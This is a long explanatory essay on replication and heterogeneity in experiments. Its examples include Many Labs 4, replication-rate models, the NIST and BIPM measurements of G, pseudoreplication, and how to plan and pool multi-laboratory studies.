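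A single failed replication also can't show why it failed, partly because the two studies may have differed in some way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus mattered to the original claim. A successful replication is ambiguous too, because both studies may have used the same faulty measure.

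### One study in many places

Researchers have to run the same study in several settings to separate variation between settings from chance. The first Many Labs project (2014) replicated 16 classic results in psychology at 36 sites. According to *How to Tell When a Result Will Replicate* (Costello and Watts, 2022), one of its tasks asked people to estimate the height of Mount Everest, to test whether a number they had seen beforehand would influence their answer. American participants' estimates were usually far from the true height, but people's estimates at some sites in other countries were within a few metres of it, and a suggested number can't have much effect on people who know the answer.

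Many Labs 4 focused on a single finding, reported by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues in 1994, that people who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The key comparison was between 12 students who wrote about death and 11 who wrote about television. The difference was 1.34 standard deviations, or 1.29 after correcting for the small sample.

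In 2016 and 2017, 17 laboratories repeated the comparison with 1,578 people in total. Buzbas and Devezer (2026) reanalysed the results in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*. Only one laboratory found a significant effect in the original direction, and seven had positive estimates. The average effect was 0.055 standard deviations, and the laboratories' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.25.

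Most of that scatter is sampling error. With about 93 people in a typical laboratory, half in each group, chance alone would give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.21. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves a tau of roughly 0.14. Chance alone would produce at least this much scatter about 11% of the time, so the effect may not have varied between the laboratories at all. If it did vary with a tau of 0.14, nearly all the true effects would lie between about −0.2 and 0.3, far below 1.29. The results of the 19-laboratory replication of the Ten Commandments study also supported a constant effect more than a varying one.

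Many Labs 4 also tested whether advice from the original researchers helps. The organisers randomly assigned some laboratories to follow detailed guidance from the original researchers, while the others designed their own version from the published description. The guidance covered details missing from the 1994 article, such as how casually the experimenters should dress, and included a more forceful anti-American essay. Buzbas and Devezer estimate a 79% chance that results varied more among the laboratories without guidance, which is only weak evidence that the advice made results more uniform.

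### Significance tests that leave out the variation

An ordinary significance test compares an effect with its sampling error only. Costello and Watts argue that it therefore understates how much results vary by chance, and that this is why many significant results do not replicate. They propose a null hypothesis in which true effects differ from one experiment to the next around an average of zero. A result is then significant only if it is large compared with

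√(SE² + tau²)

Suppose the average effect is zero, tau is 0.1 standard deviations, and an experiment compares two groups of 5,000 people. The standard error is 0.02, so an observed difference of 0.1 is five standard errors from zero and looks conclusive. But once the variation in true effects is included, the standard deviation of the observed difference is √(0.02² + 0.1²), or about 0.1, so the result is only about one standard deviation from zero. About 70% of such experiments would be significant in one direction or the other by the ordinary test, and the percentage would be higher with larger samples.

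Costello and Watts applied their test to data from the first Many Labs project and found that many results that were significant by the ordinary test were consistent with random variation. The chances of replication predicted by their test also correlated strongly with the observed replication rates. In a separate paper, they applied the same method to the mass of the W boson, a subatomic particle. A 2022 measurement at Fermilab was higher than theory predicted, with a p-value below one in a million, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for variation between experiments.

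The test needs an estimate of tau, which a single experiment cannot provide. Like a meta-analytic average, it can also miss real effects that are positive in some places and negative in others.

### Populations, designs and analyses

Running one protocol at many sites shows how much an effect varies between populations, but estimates can also vary because researchers choose different designs and analyses. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) treats population, design and analysis as three separate sources of variation. Each source needs its own kind of project, as Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*. Researchers can study variation in design by running replications that vary the design, and variation in analysis by giving several teams the same data and question,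 as in a well-known study of racial bias among football referees.

Such many-analyst projects are an extreme case of results that are not independent. An ordinary meta-analysis of 100 teams' estimates would treat them as 100 separate samples, although there is only one. Bartoš and colleagues propose that the combined standard error should be

√(SE² + tau²/K)

where K is the number of teams and tau measures how much their estimates differ because of the analysis. If SE is 0.15 and tau is 0.10, then 100 teams give a standard error of about 0.15. The usual random-effects formula would give 0.018. More analysts can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis, but the sampling error of the one data set remains.

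### A replication rate that varies

Buzbas and Devezer, who also wrote *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, argue that replication rates cannot separate sound findings from unsound ones, or healthy fields from unhealthy ones. They start with exact replications. If a laboratory could repeat an experiment exactly, without end, some fixed proportion of the runs would succeed. Call this proportion φ. Real replications are not exact, and each way of running the experiment, with its own participants, materials and procedure, has its own φ. Let μ be the average of φ over all the acceptable ways of running it, and let

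ρ = variance of φ / [μ(1 − μ)]

ρ is 0 if every way of running the experiment has the same chance of success, and 1 if each way either always succeeds or always fails. Test B is always right or always wrong, so its ρ is 1.

In their first model, which they call the benchmark, all the replications in a series share one φ, because they all share one way of running the experiment. If m replications produce a certain proportion of successes, the variance of that proportion as an estimate of μ is

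μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

As m grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the second approaches ρ, so the variance never falls below μ(1 − μ)ρ. If μ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.1, the standard error is 0.13 with 100 replications and can't fall below 0.126 with more. If ρ were zero, 100 replications would give a standard error of 0.04. As in the poll about the Emperor of China, the error remains because every run shares the same unknown departure from the average.

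Buzbas and Devezer express the loss as an effective number of replications, m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. At a ρ of 0.1, the Open Science Collaboration's 100 replications are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and SCORE's 274 to about 10. Buzbas and Devezer also compare a finding that replicates 80% of the time on average with one that replicates 20% of the time. After 50 exact replications of each, 95% of outcomes fall between 70% and 90% for the first and between 10% and 30% for the second. With a ρ of 0.15, the ranges are 46% to 100% and 0% to 54%, which overlap.

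In the second model, called operational, every replication has its own φ because each laboratory makes its own choices. If each laboratory contributes one verdict, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/m, the same as for exact replications. This variance does not depend on ρ, so the verdicts contain no information about ρ.

If each laboratory runs an experiment once and about half succeed, the results cannot show whether half the laboratories would always succeed and the other half always fail, or whether every laboratory would succeed half the time. Adding more laboratories does not help, because the results look like tosses of a fair coin in both cases. Running the experiment twice in each laboratory distinguishes the two cases, because a laboratory's two results always agree in the first case and agree only half the time in the second.

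### How strong is their case?

To estimate ρ in practice, Buzbas and Devezer used the measured effects from Many Labs 4 instead of the verdicts. They fitted a normal distribution to the 17 estimates, calculated each laboratory's chance of getting a positive estimate, and derived μ and ρ from those chances. They found a μ of 0.57 and a ρ of 0.37, which would make the 17 replications worth 2.4 independent ones under the benchmark model. They conclude that nobody can infer the finding's true replication rate from this series.

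The figure for ρ is too high, because the calculation treats all the scatter between the estimates as variation in the true effects. Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that they ignored the noise in the estimates and say they meant only to illustrate the scale of the problem. With a tau of 0.14 instead of 0.25, ρ is about 0.2, and the data are also compatible with zero. Their μ is the average chance of a positive estimate, which is 50% when there is no effect, so a value of 0.57 is close to what a null effect would give. Many Labs 4 is uninformative about the replication rate, but it estimates the average effect precisely, at 0.055 with a standard error of 0.06.

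For projects such as SCORE, the argument about the floor is weaker than the argument about verdicts. Different teams replicated different claims, which resembles the operational model, and Buzbas and Devezer call that model the faithful description of replication practice. Under that model, 274 replications count as 274 independent replications, apart from the dependence between claims in the same paper. The figure of 10 applies only if the benchmark model is right and ρ is 0.1, which they chose as an illustration.

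Adding replications to a project still leaves some uncertainty, because they all share certain choices, such as the definition of success. SCORE's success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition, and replicating another thousand claims would not settle which one to use.

Buzbas and Devezer make a stronger point when they say that an average replication rate does not describe any individual finding. A rate of 50% could mean that half the claims nearly always replicate and half almost never do, or that every claim has a 50% chance of replicating. The verdicts alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but other information can help. Vu and Faridani forecast the outcomes of three earlier replication projects from the p-values of the original studies. Their forecasts had a smaller average error than those of prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes, and were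 consistent with the observed rates. Findings with different p-values had very different chances of replicating, so the verdicts did provide useful information. However, the forecasts describe groups of findings, and a single finding with a 25% chance of replicating may still be true.

Their model assumes that the true effect is the same in the replication as in the original. Its success therefore suggests that low power in the original studies explains most of the failures, and that differences between settings explain little. This evidence is indirect, because the three projects were fairly small and the forecasts could be accurate even if the true effect varied somewhat between settings.

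Researchers also dispute whether a rate near 50% is low. Buzbas and Devezer object that nobody has specified what replication rate a healthy field would produce, since the answer depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, makes the same objection and adds that the best rate would be lower for exploratory research than for research that people are about to apply. In the studies he collected, forecasters expected about 63% of findings to replicate, and about 50% did. He doubts that this gap of 13 percentage points amounts to a crisis. Tyner and colleagues agree that nobody knows the optimal rate and see the real problem as overconfidence in published claims.

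Even without knowing the optimal replication rate, we can compare SCORE's success rate with the rate expected from statistical power. Its replications had enough power that at least 80% should have succeeded if the published effect sizes were accurate and carried over to the new samples. Only about half did, so many published estimates were too large or did not carry over. Buzbas and Devezer call such comparisons ill-founded because selection inflates the original estimates. But the comparison is useful because it detects that inflation, which anyone who takes a published effect size at face value needs to know about. SCORE's rate is good evidence about inflation, but it is poor evidence for ranking the six fields and doesn't show whether a particular claim is true.

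### The gravitational constant

Physicists rarely call a replication simply a success or a failure, because their experiments give a number with a stated error. The stated errors can still be far too small. For the gravitational constant, G, CODATA multiplies the stated errors of the 16 accepted measurements by 3.9. Before that increase, the result that the BIPM published in 2014 was 7.7 standard errors from the recommended value, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*. An earlier BIPM result, from 2001, was 4.8 away. Both were above the recommended value, so the BIPM had reproduced its own result but disagreed with everyone else's. In 2023 Clive Speake and colleagues tested whether stray magnetic fields near the apparatus could explain the high values and concluded that this was unlikely.

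Physicists at NIST had already borrowed the BIPM's balance, which the BIPM shipped to them in 2015. They kept the original mechanical parts at first but built nearly all the electronics and software themselves (*Design of electrostatic feedback for an experiment to measure G*, 2022). They later replaced the disk that carries the inner masses with one whose top and bottom were parallel.

Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the BIPM's. His colleague Patrick Abbott therefore subtracted a secret number from some of the measured masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, then realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it during a conference talk in July 2024.

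NIST has published two versions of the result, and both disagree with the BIPM's. The abstract by Schlamminger and colleagues in NIST's publications database gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². NIST's April 2026 news release gives 6.67387 without an error, and Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* gives the same figure. Both values are lower than the BIPM's 6.67554 by more than ten times the BIPM's stated error, and both are much closer than the BIPM's to 6.67430, the average of the 16 earlier measurements.

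The NIST team measured G in four ways. It used copper masses and then sapphire ones, and with each it either let the balance twist freely or held it still with a voltage. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, quotes the separate results from the journal article:

| | Balance twists freely | Voltage holds the balance still |
|---|---|---|
| Copper masses | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 |
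| Sapphire masses | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 |

NIST's news release describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but Kumar calculates that the four values, allowing for the errors they share, have a Q of 25 on 3 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a Q that large about once in 66,000 attempts. The errors would have to be 2.9 times as large as stated to account for the scatter, which is close to the factor of 3.0 that Kumar finds for the earlier measurements without the BIPM's 2014 result. The new values agree with the earlier ones (p = 0.38) if all the stated errors, including NIST's, are about three times too small, but they still conflict if only the errors on the earlier values are too small. CODATA expects to release its next set of recommended values in early 2027, according to its *Mission and objectives*.

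The four measurements also help identify one of the errors. With both kinds of mass, the freely twisting balance gave a higher value than the balance held still. A wrong calibration would make the difference in torque (twisting force) proportional to the gravitational torque, and so more than twice as large for copper as for sapphire. Kumar finds instead that the difference is about 1.9 piconewton metres for both, which suggests a small constant torque that affects only one way of measuring. Repeating the experiment with copper alone could not have distinguished the two explanations. However, a constant torque of that size changes the copper result by only about 0.006%, about a quarter of the gap between NIST and the BIPM.

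## How should repeated experiments be planned and analysed?

The NIST team's four values for G came from one balance in one laboratory, so they were not four independent repetitions. Kumar had to allow for their shared errors before comparing them. Researchers planning a series of experiments can deal with this problem in advance by deciding what will count as one repetition, how to divide their subjects between laboratories, and when they will pool the results.

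### What counts as one repetition

Suppose a biologist gives a drug to six mice, leaves six untreated, and measures three blood samples from each mouse. Each group then has 18 readings but only six mice. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to sample sizes in animal research, calls the three samples technical repeats and the mice biological repeats. Technical repeats reduce measurement error, but only biological repeats show how much mice differ.

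Analysing the 18 readings as if they came from 18 mice is a mistake called pseudoreplication. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 between mice and 0.5 between samples from the same mouse. The average for a group of six mice then has a standard error of 0.42, but treating the 18 readings as independent gives 0.26. A biologist who uses 0.26 will find a "significant" effect of a useless drug more than 20% of the time. Averaging each mouse's three samples first, so that each mouse contributes one number, solves the problem.

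The experiments on great apes raise the same issue. Krupenye's team tested 40 apes in the first experiment and 30 in the second, and Ly and colleagues note that 29 of those 30 had also been in the first. The pooled 37 correct looks out of 52 therefore come from at most 41 animals, and at least 11 apes contributed two looks.

Testing some apes in both experiments does no harm if an ape that doesn't understand false beliefs looks at random each time. It exaggerates the pooled evidence if apes have habits, such as favouring one side, that make an animal's two looks agree. If they always agreed, the 52 looks would carry as much information as 28 to 37 independent ones, depending on how many apes looked in both experiments. The pooled result would then be 2.2 to 2.6 standard errors from chance instead of 3.1. That would still be evidence of an effect, but weaker than the Bayes factor of 18.96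 suggests. New apes would also have been a better test of a claim about great apes in general.

What counts as a repetition depends on the claim. Neuroscientists often record a lot of data from two or three animals, and *What to do if N is two?* (2021) argues that pooling such data supports a conclusion only about the animals in the study. The pooled data can prove that an effect exists, but not how common it is. The paper recommends that journals accept studies of a single animal, since a second one doesn't change the kind of conclusion the data allow. *The statistical power of three monkeys* defends the custom of requiring the same result in a second animal. It finds that testing three animals and accepting results found in at least two gives a good balance between false positives and missed effects. The two positions are compatible if the first is about whether an effect exists and the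 second is about whether it is typical.

Repetitions can also be partly independent. Lazic (2025), in *Internal Replication as a Tool for Evaluating Reproducibility in Preclinical Experiments*, sorts the repeats within a single study by whether they are fully or partly independent and by whether they run one after another, overlap or run side by side. Three runs of a cell culture experiment are only partly independent if they use the same stock of cells. Lazic advises making the runs as independent as possible and including both treated and untreated samples in each. If all the treated samples are in one run and all the untreated samples in another, nobody can separate the effect of the treatment from the difference between the runs.

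### Three runs in one laboratory

Biologists commonly run an experiment three times in their own laboratory. Some publish one "representative" run, others pool all three, and others accept a result if at least two of the three runs were significant.

If a laboratory runs an experiment three times, publishing one run wastes the other two, and choosing a significant one biases the result. Pooling is safe only if the laboratory would have pooled the runs whatever the new data showed. According to Souto-Maior's *Extraordinarily corrupt or statistically commonplace?*, laboratories often pool a repeat only if it improves the result. Suppose a laboratory reports an effect if either the first run or the first two runs together reach p < 0.05. If there is no effect, it will still report one 8.3% of the time, or 10.7% of the time if it can also add a third run and test all three together. Ter Schure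 and Grünwald recommend e-values instead of p-values for laboratories that want to add runs freely.

The statistician George Savva, in *Running bigger experiments is better than internal replication of smaller experiments*, analyses the two-out-of-three rule. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The chance that at least two runs are significant is

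Real effect: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

No effect: 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007

The two-out-of-three rule has lower false-positive and false-negative rates than a single run, but it takes three times the work. Savva calculates that one experiment with only twice as many subjects as a single run, and a threshold of about 0.007, has the same error rates. Skipping the third run when the first two agree reduces the average to between 2.1 and 2.3 runs, which is still more work than the one larger experiment. A laboratory that pools all three runs and uses the stricter threshold will miss a real effect 1.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% under the two-out-of-three rule.

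Requiring at least two of three runs to be significant works worst when the runs are small. If each run has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, this rule detects it only 22% of the time, which is less often than a single run would. Three runs that each give p = 0.07 count as three failures under the rule, although combined they give p = 0.002.

Savva's comparison assumes that the runs differ only by sampling error. An effect may also vary from day to day, for instance with room temperature. Suppose the effect is zero on average but varies between days with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of one run. Three runs on different days then satisfy the two-out-of-three rule 7% of the time, whereas Savva's single larger experiment, done entirely in one day, gives a false positive 12% of the time. Repeating the experiment on different days is therefore useful, even though counting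 significant results is a poor way to analyse the repeats. Savva recommends one large experiment spread over several days, with treated and untreated subjects on each, so that the analysis can include the variation between days. *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* proposes a similar plan for testing cancer drugs in mice.

### Requiring two successful trials

The US Food and Drug Administration normally applies a stricter version of the two-out-of-three rule, requiring two trials that are each significant at a one-sided level of 0.025. According to *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023), a useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025²) of passing both trials if they are independent.

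The rule can reject a pair of trials with stronger combined evidence than a pair it accepts. For two trials of equal size, Z-scores of 2.0 and 2.0 pass with a pooled p-value of 0.0023, while Z-scores of 4.5 and 0.1 fail with a pooled p-value of 0.0006. Pooling gives better evidence if both trials measure the same effect. But if the first trial had a hidden fault, or the drug works only in the first trial's patients, the regulator needs to know about the second trial's near-zero result. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) describes the intuition behind the rule as a requirement that each study be convincing on its own, which a meta-analysis does not guarantee.

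Under an intermediate method, due to Edgington, the drug passes if the two p-values add up to at most about 0.035. A useless drug again has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing. One trial can be slightly weaker than the two-trials rule permits if the other is strong enough, so p-values of 0.03 and 0.004 pass. But neither p-value can exceed 0.035, so a convincing trial can't make up for a failed one.

### When the effect differs between sites

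The mouse study that Lazic reanalysed shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Researchers at three sites in the United States gave some male mice the hormone 17α-estradiol and recorded how long all of them lived. The analysis included 438 mice. At the Jackson Laboratory the drug had no effect, while at the University of Texas site it had a large one. Lazic reports three tests:

| Comparison | p-value |
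|---|---|
| Average effect, compared with the variation between mice | 0.002 |
| Differences in the effect between sites, compared with the variation between mice | 0.024 |
| Average effect, compared with its variation between sites | 0.254 |

The top row concerns the average effect at these three sites, and the bottom row concerns sites in general. With only three sites, the average effect would have to be at least 4.3 times its standard error to reach significance in the last test, so the p-value of 0.254 is little evidence against an effect. Lazic therefore considers this test of limited value and recommends that researchers always report how the effect varied across runs or sites. Many laboratories remove that information before the analysis by rescaling each run to its own control group.

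Statisticians have long known about the problem. Lazic quotes William Sealy Gosset, who wrote in 1936 that manure trials often gave a significant result one year and an equally significant result in the opposite direction in another year or field.

### Subjects or laboratories?

Suppose k laboratories each test n subjects. Laboratory i has its own true effect, which differs from the general average μ by uᵢ. The uᵢ have a standard deviation of tau, as in the hierarchical model. Individual subjects differ with a standard deviation of σ. The laboratory's result is

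μ + uᵢ + (average of n individual errors)

The variance of this result is tau² + σ²/n. Averaging over k independent laboratories divides it by k, so the variance of the overall average is

tau²/k + σ²/(kn)

More subjects reduce only the σ² term, while more laboratories reduce both.

Suppose σ is 1 and τ is 0.1. One laboratory with unlimited subjects has a standard error of 0.1, because the variance can't fall below τ². A team that tested one subject in each of 101 laboratories would have the same standard error, since its variance would be (0.01 + 1)/101, or 0.01. The table compares three ways of testing 400 subjects. An analysis that ignores τ gives a standard error of 0.05 for all three.

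| Laboratories | Subjects in each | True standard error | How often a "95%" interval that ignores tau contains μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.112 | 62% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.071 | 83% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.052 | 94% |

Recruiting more subjects in one laboratory makes the interval less likely to contain μ. With 10,000 subjects the true standard error is still 0.1, but the interval is so narrow that it contains μ only about 15% of the time.

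Opening a new laboratory usually costs more than testing another subject. Let a laboratory have a fixed cost equal to that of c subjects, so that the whole project costs k(c + n). Multiplying this cost by the variance cancels k and leaves

c × tau² + σ² + n × tau² + c × σ²/n

For a given budget, the best n makes this expression as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

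n = (σ/tau) × √c

The best number of subjects in each laboratory therefore does not depend on the total budget. A larger budget should pay for more laboratories of the same size. If a laboratory costs as much as 25 subjects, the best n is 10 × 5, or 50. With a budget equal to the cost of 750 subjects, the options include these:

| Laboratories | Subjects in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 725 | 0.107 |
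| 6 | 100 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.055 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.058 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.092 |

Halving or doubling the best n increases the standard error by only about 5%. This is useful because researchers rarely know tau before they start, and a guess that is wrong by a factor of two will still give a nearly optimal plan. (If each laboratory compares two equal groups, σ doubles in these formulas, and so does the best n.)

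The formula omits any error that all the laboratories share, so if a fault in their shared apparatus is plausible, some of them should use different apparatus. It also applies only to the general average effect, not to the effect in any one place.

### One original and one replication

Most replicated findings have only two results, the original and one replication, which are too few to estimate tau well. Suppose both studies have the same standard error and tau equals it, so that real differences matter as much as sampling error. The Q test will then detect the variation only 17% of the time. The DerSimonian–Laird formula will estimate tau as zero 52% of the time, compared with 68% if there were no variation. For the Q test to have an 80% chance of detecting the variation, tau would have to be nearly eight times the standard error. *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"* (2023),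 which examines pairs of trials with the same or nearly the same protocol, also finds that variation between two studies is very hard to judge unless it is substantial.

The estimated average then depends on what the researcher assumes about tau. Suppose an original study found an effect of 0.50 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.20, and a larger replication found 0.16 with a standard error of 0.10. The difference has a p-value of 0.13, so the results are compatible by the usual 0.05 threshold.

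| Treatment of tau | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Taken as 0.1 from similar studies | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
| Taken as 0.2 from similar studies | 0.29 | −0.05 to 0.63 |
| Estimated from the two results | 0.29 | −1.8 to 2.4 |

The last row uses the Hartung–Knapp method, which allows for the uncertainty in tau. With two studies it multiplies the standard error by 12.7, so the interval becomes too wide to be useful. Gonnermann, Framke and colleagues (2015) examined the method for this case in *No solution yet for combining two independent studies* and concluded that there was no satisfactory way to combine two studies whose true effects may differ.

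Assuming that there is no variation between studies (tau is zero) is reasonable when one team runs two trials at the same time under one protocol. For other pairs, the assumption makes false positives more common. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* compared nine measures of success in 648 simulated scenarios of animal studies followed by human ones. Most measures kept the false positive rate at the intended level when there was no variation between studies, but the rate rose above that level as the variation grew.

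Borrowing tau from similar studies bases it on data, if such studies exist. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* reports tests of 152 published differences between mouse strains in three laboratories and measures how much those differences varied between laboratories. A single laboratory can add this variation to its own margin of error before it publishes a result. The weakness is that someone has to judge which studies are similar, and in the example above the choice between 0.1 and 0.2 determines whether the interval excludes zero.

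Reporting the two results side by side requires no assumption about tau. The original gave 0.50 (0.11 to 0.89) and the replication 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.36). Separate reporting is usually best when the original was published because it was significant, since its estimate is then probably too high. Pooling formulas give the same answer whichever study came first, so they can't correct for this overestimate. A reader who suspects selection should give most weight to the replication. The report can add a pooled estimate with a borrowed tau if it also shows how the estimate changes with tau.

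Researchers can also avoid the problem when they plan the replication. The median replication in SCORE had 545 subjects. If σ is 1 and tau is 0.1, testing them all in one laboratory gives a standard error of 0.109 for the general effect, while dividing them among ten laboratories gives 0.053. The ten results also give a rough estimate of tau, which a single replication can't provide.

### Deciding whether to pool

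Researchers sometimes pool results before checking whether they agree. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi, 2026) reviewed ten software engineering studies from 2021 to 2025 that included replications. In three of them, researchers had pooled the data without first checking whether each replication was compatible with the original. One of these three included an experiment and 11 replications, but the researchers never reported whether any of the replications had succeeded. Ten studies are too few to show how common this mistake is, but it is easy to make because software will average any set of numbers.

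The following order of questions puts the check before the average. The mouse lifespan study serves as the example.

1. What is the claim about, and what is one independent repetition of it? For a claim about the three sites, each mouse is a repetition. For a claim about laboratories in general, each site is, and there are only three.

2. Are all the results available? The data include all three sites, so nobody has left out a site with a disappointing result. If results are missing because of what they showed, researchers should find them or rely on studies that were certain to be reported.

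3. What error could all the runs share? If the three sites had used one contaminated batch of the drug, their agreement would not have revealed it. When a shared fault is plausible, the next run should change the suspected part, and pooling can wait.

4. Are the results compatible? Destefanis and colleagues recommend stating the criterion before seeing the results and basing it on the sizes of the effects, not on whether each one is significant. In the mouse study the effects differ between sites with a p-value of 0.024, so by the usual threshold of 0.05 they are not compatible.

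5. If the results look compatible, could the check have missed a difference that matters? With 20 large studies, probably not. With two studies, it easily could, so researchers should assume a tau of zero only if they have a reason besides the test, such as a common protocol. Otherwise they should use a borrowed tau or report the results separately.

6. If the results are not compatible, why not? The mice at different sites also differed in their average lifespan, which suggests that something in their surroundings or care mattered. The statistician Keith O'Rourke, in *What to make of reported statistical analysis summaries*, advises using the average from a hierarchical model only if the variation is biological and not the result of faults in the studies.

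For the mice, these questions lead to a separate estimate for each of the three sites and no general figure for the drug's effect. Adding a fourth and fifth site would be more informative than adding mice at the first three. Destefanis and colleagues also ask researchers to say when a result is inconclusive, which only one of their ten studies did. These data are inconclusive about whether 17α-estradiol would affect the lifespan of male mice at a new site, even though the average effect at the three original sites has a p-value of 0.002.
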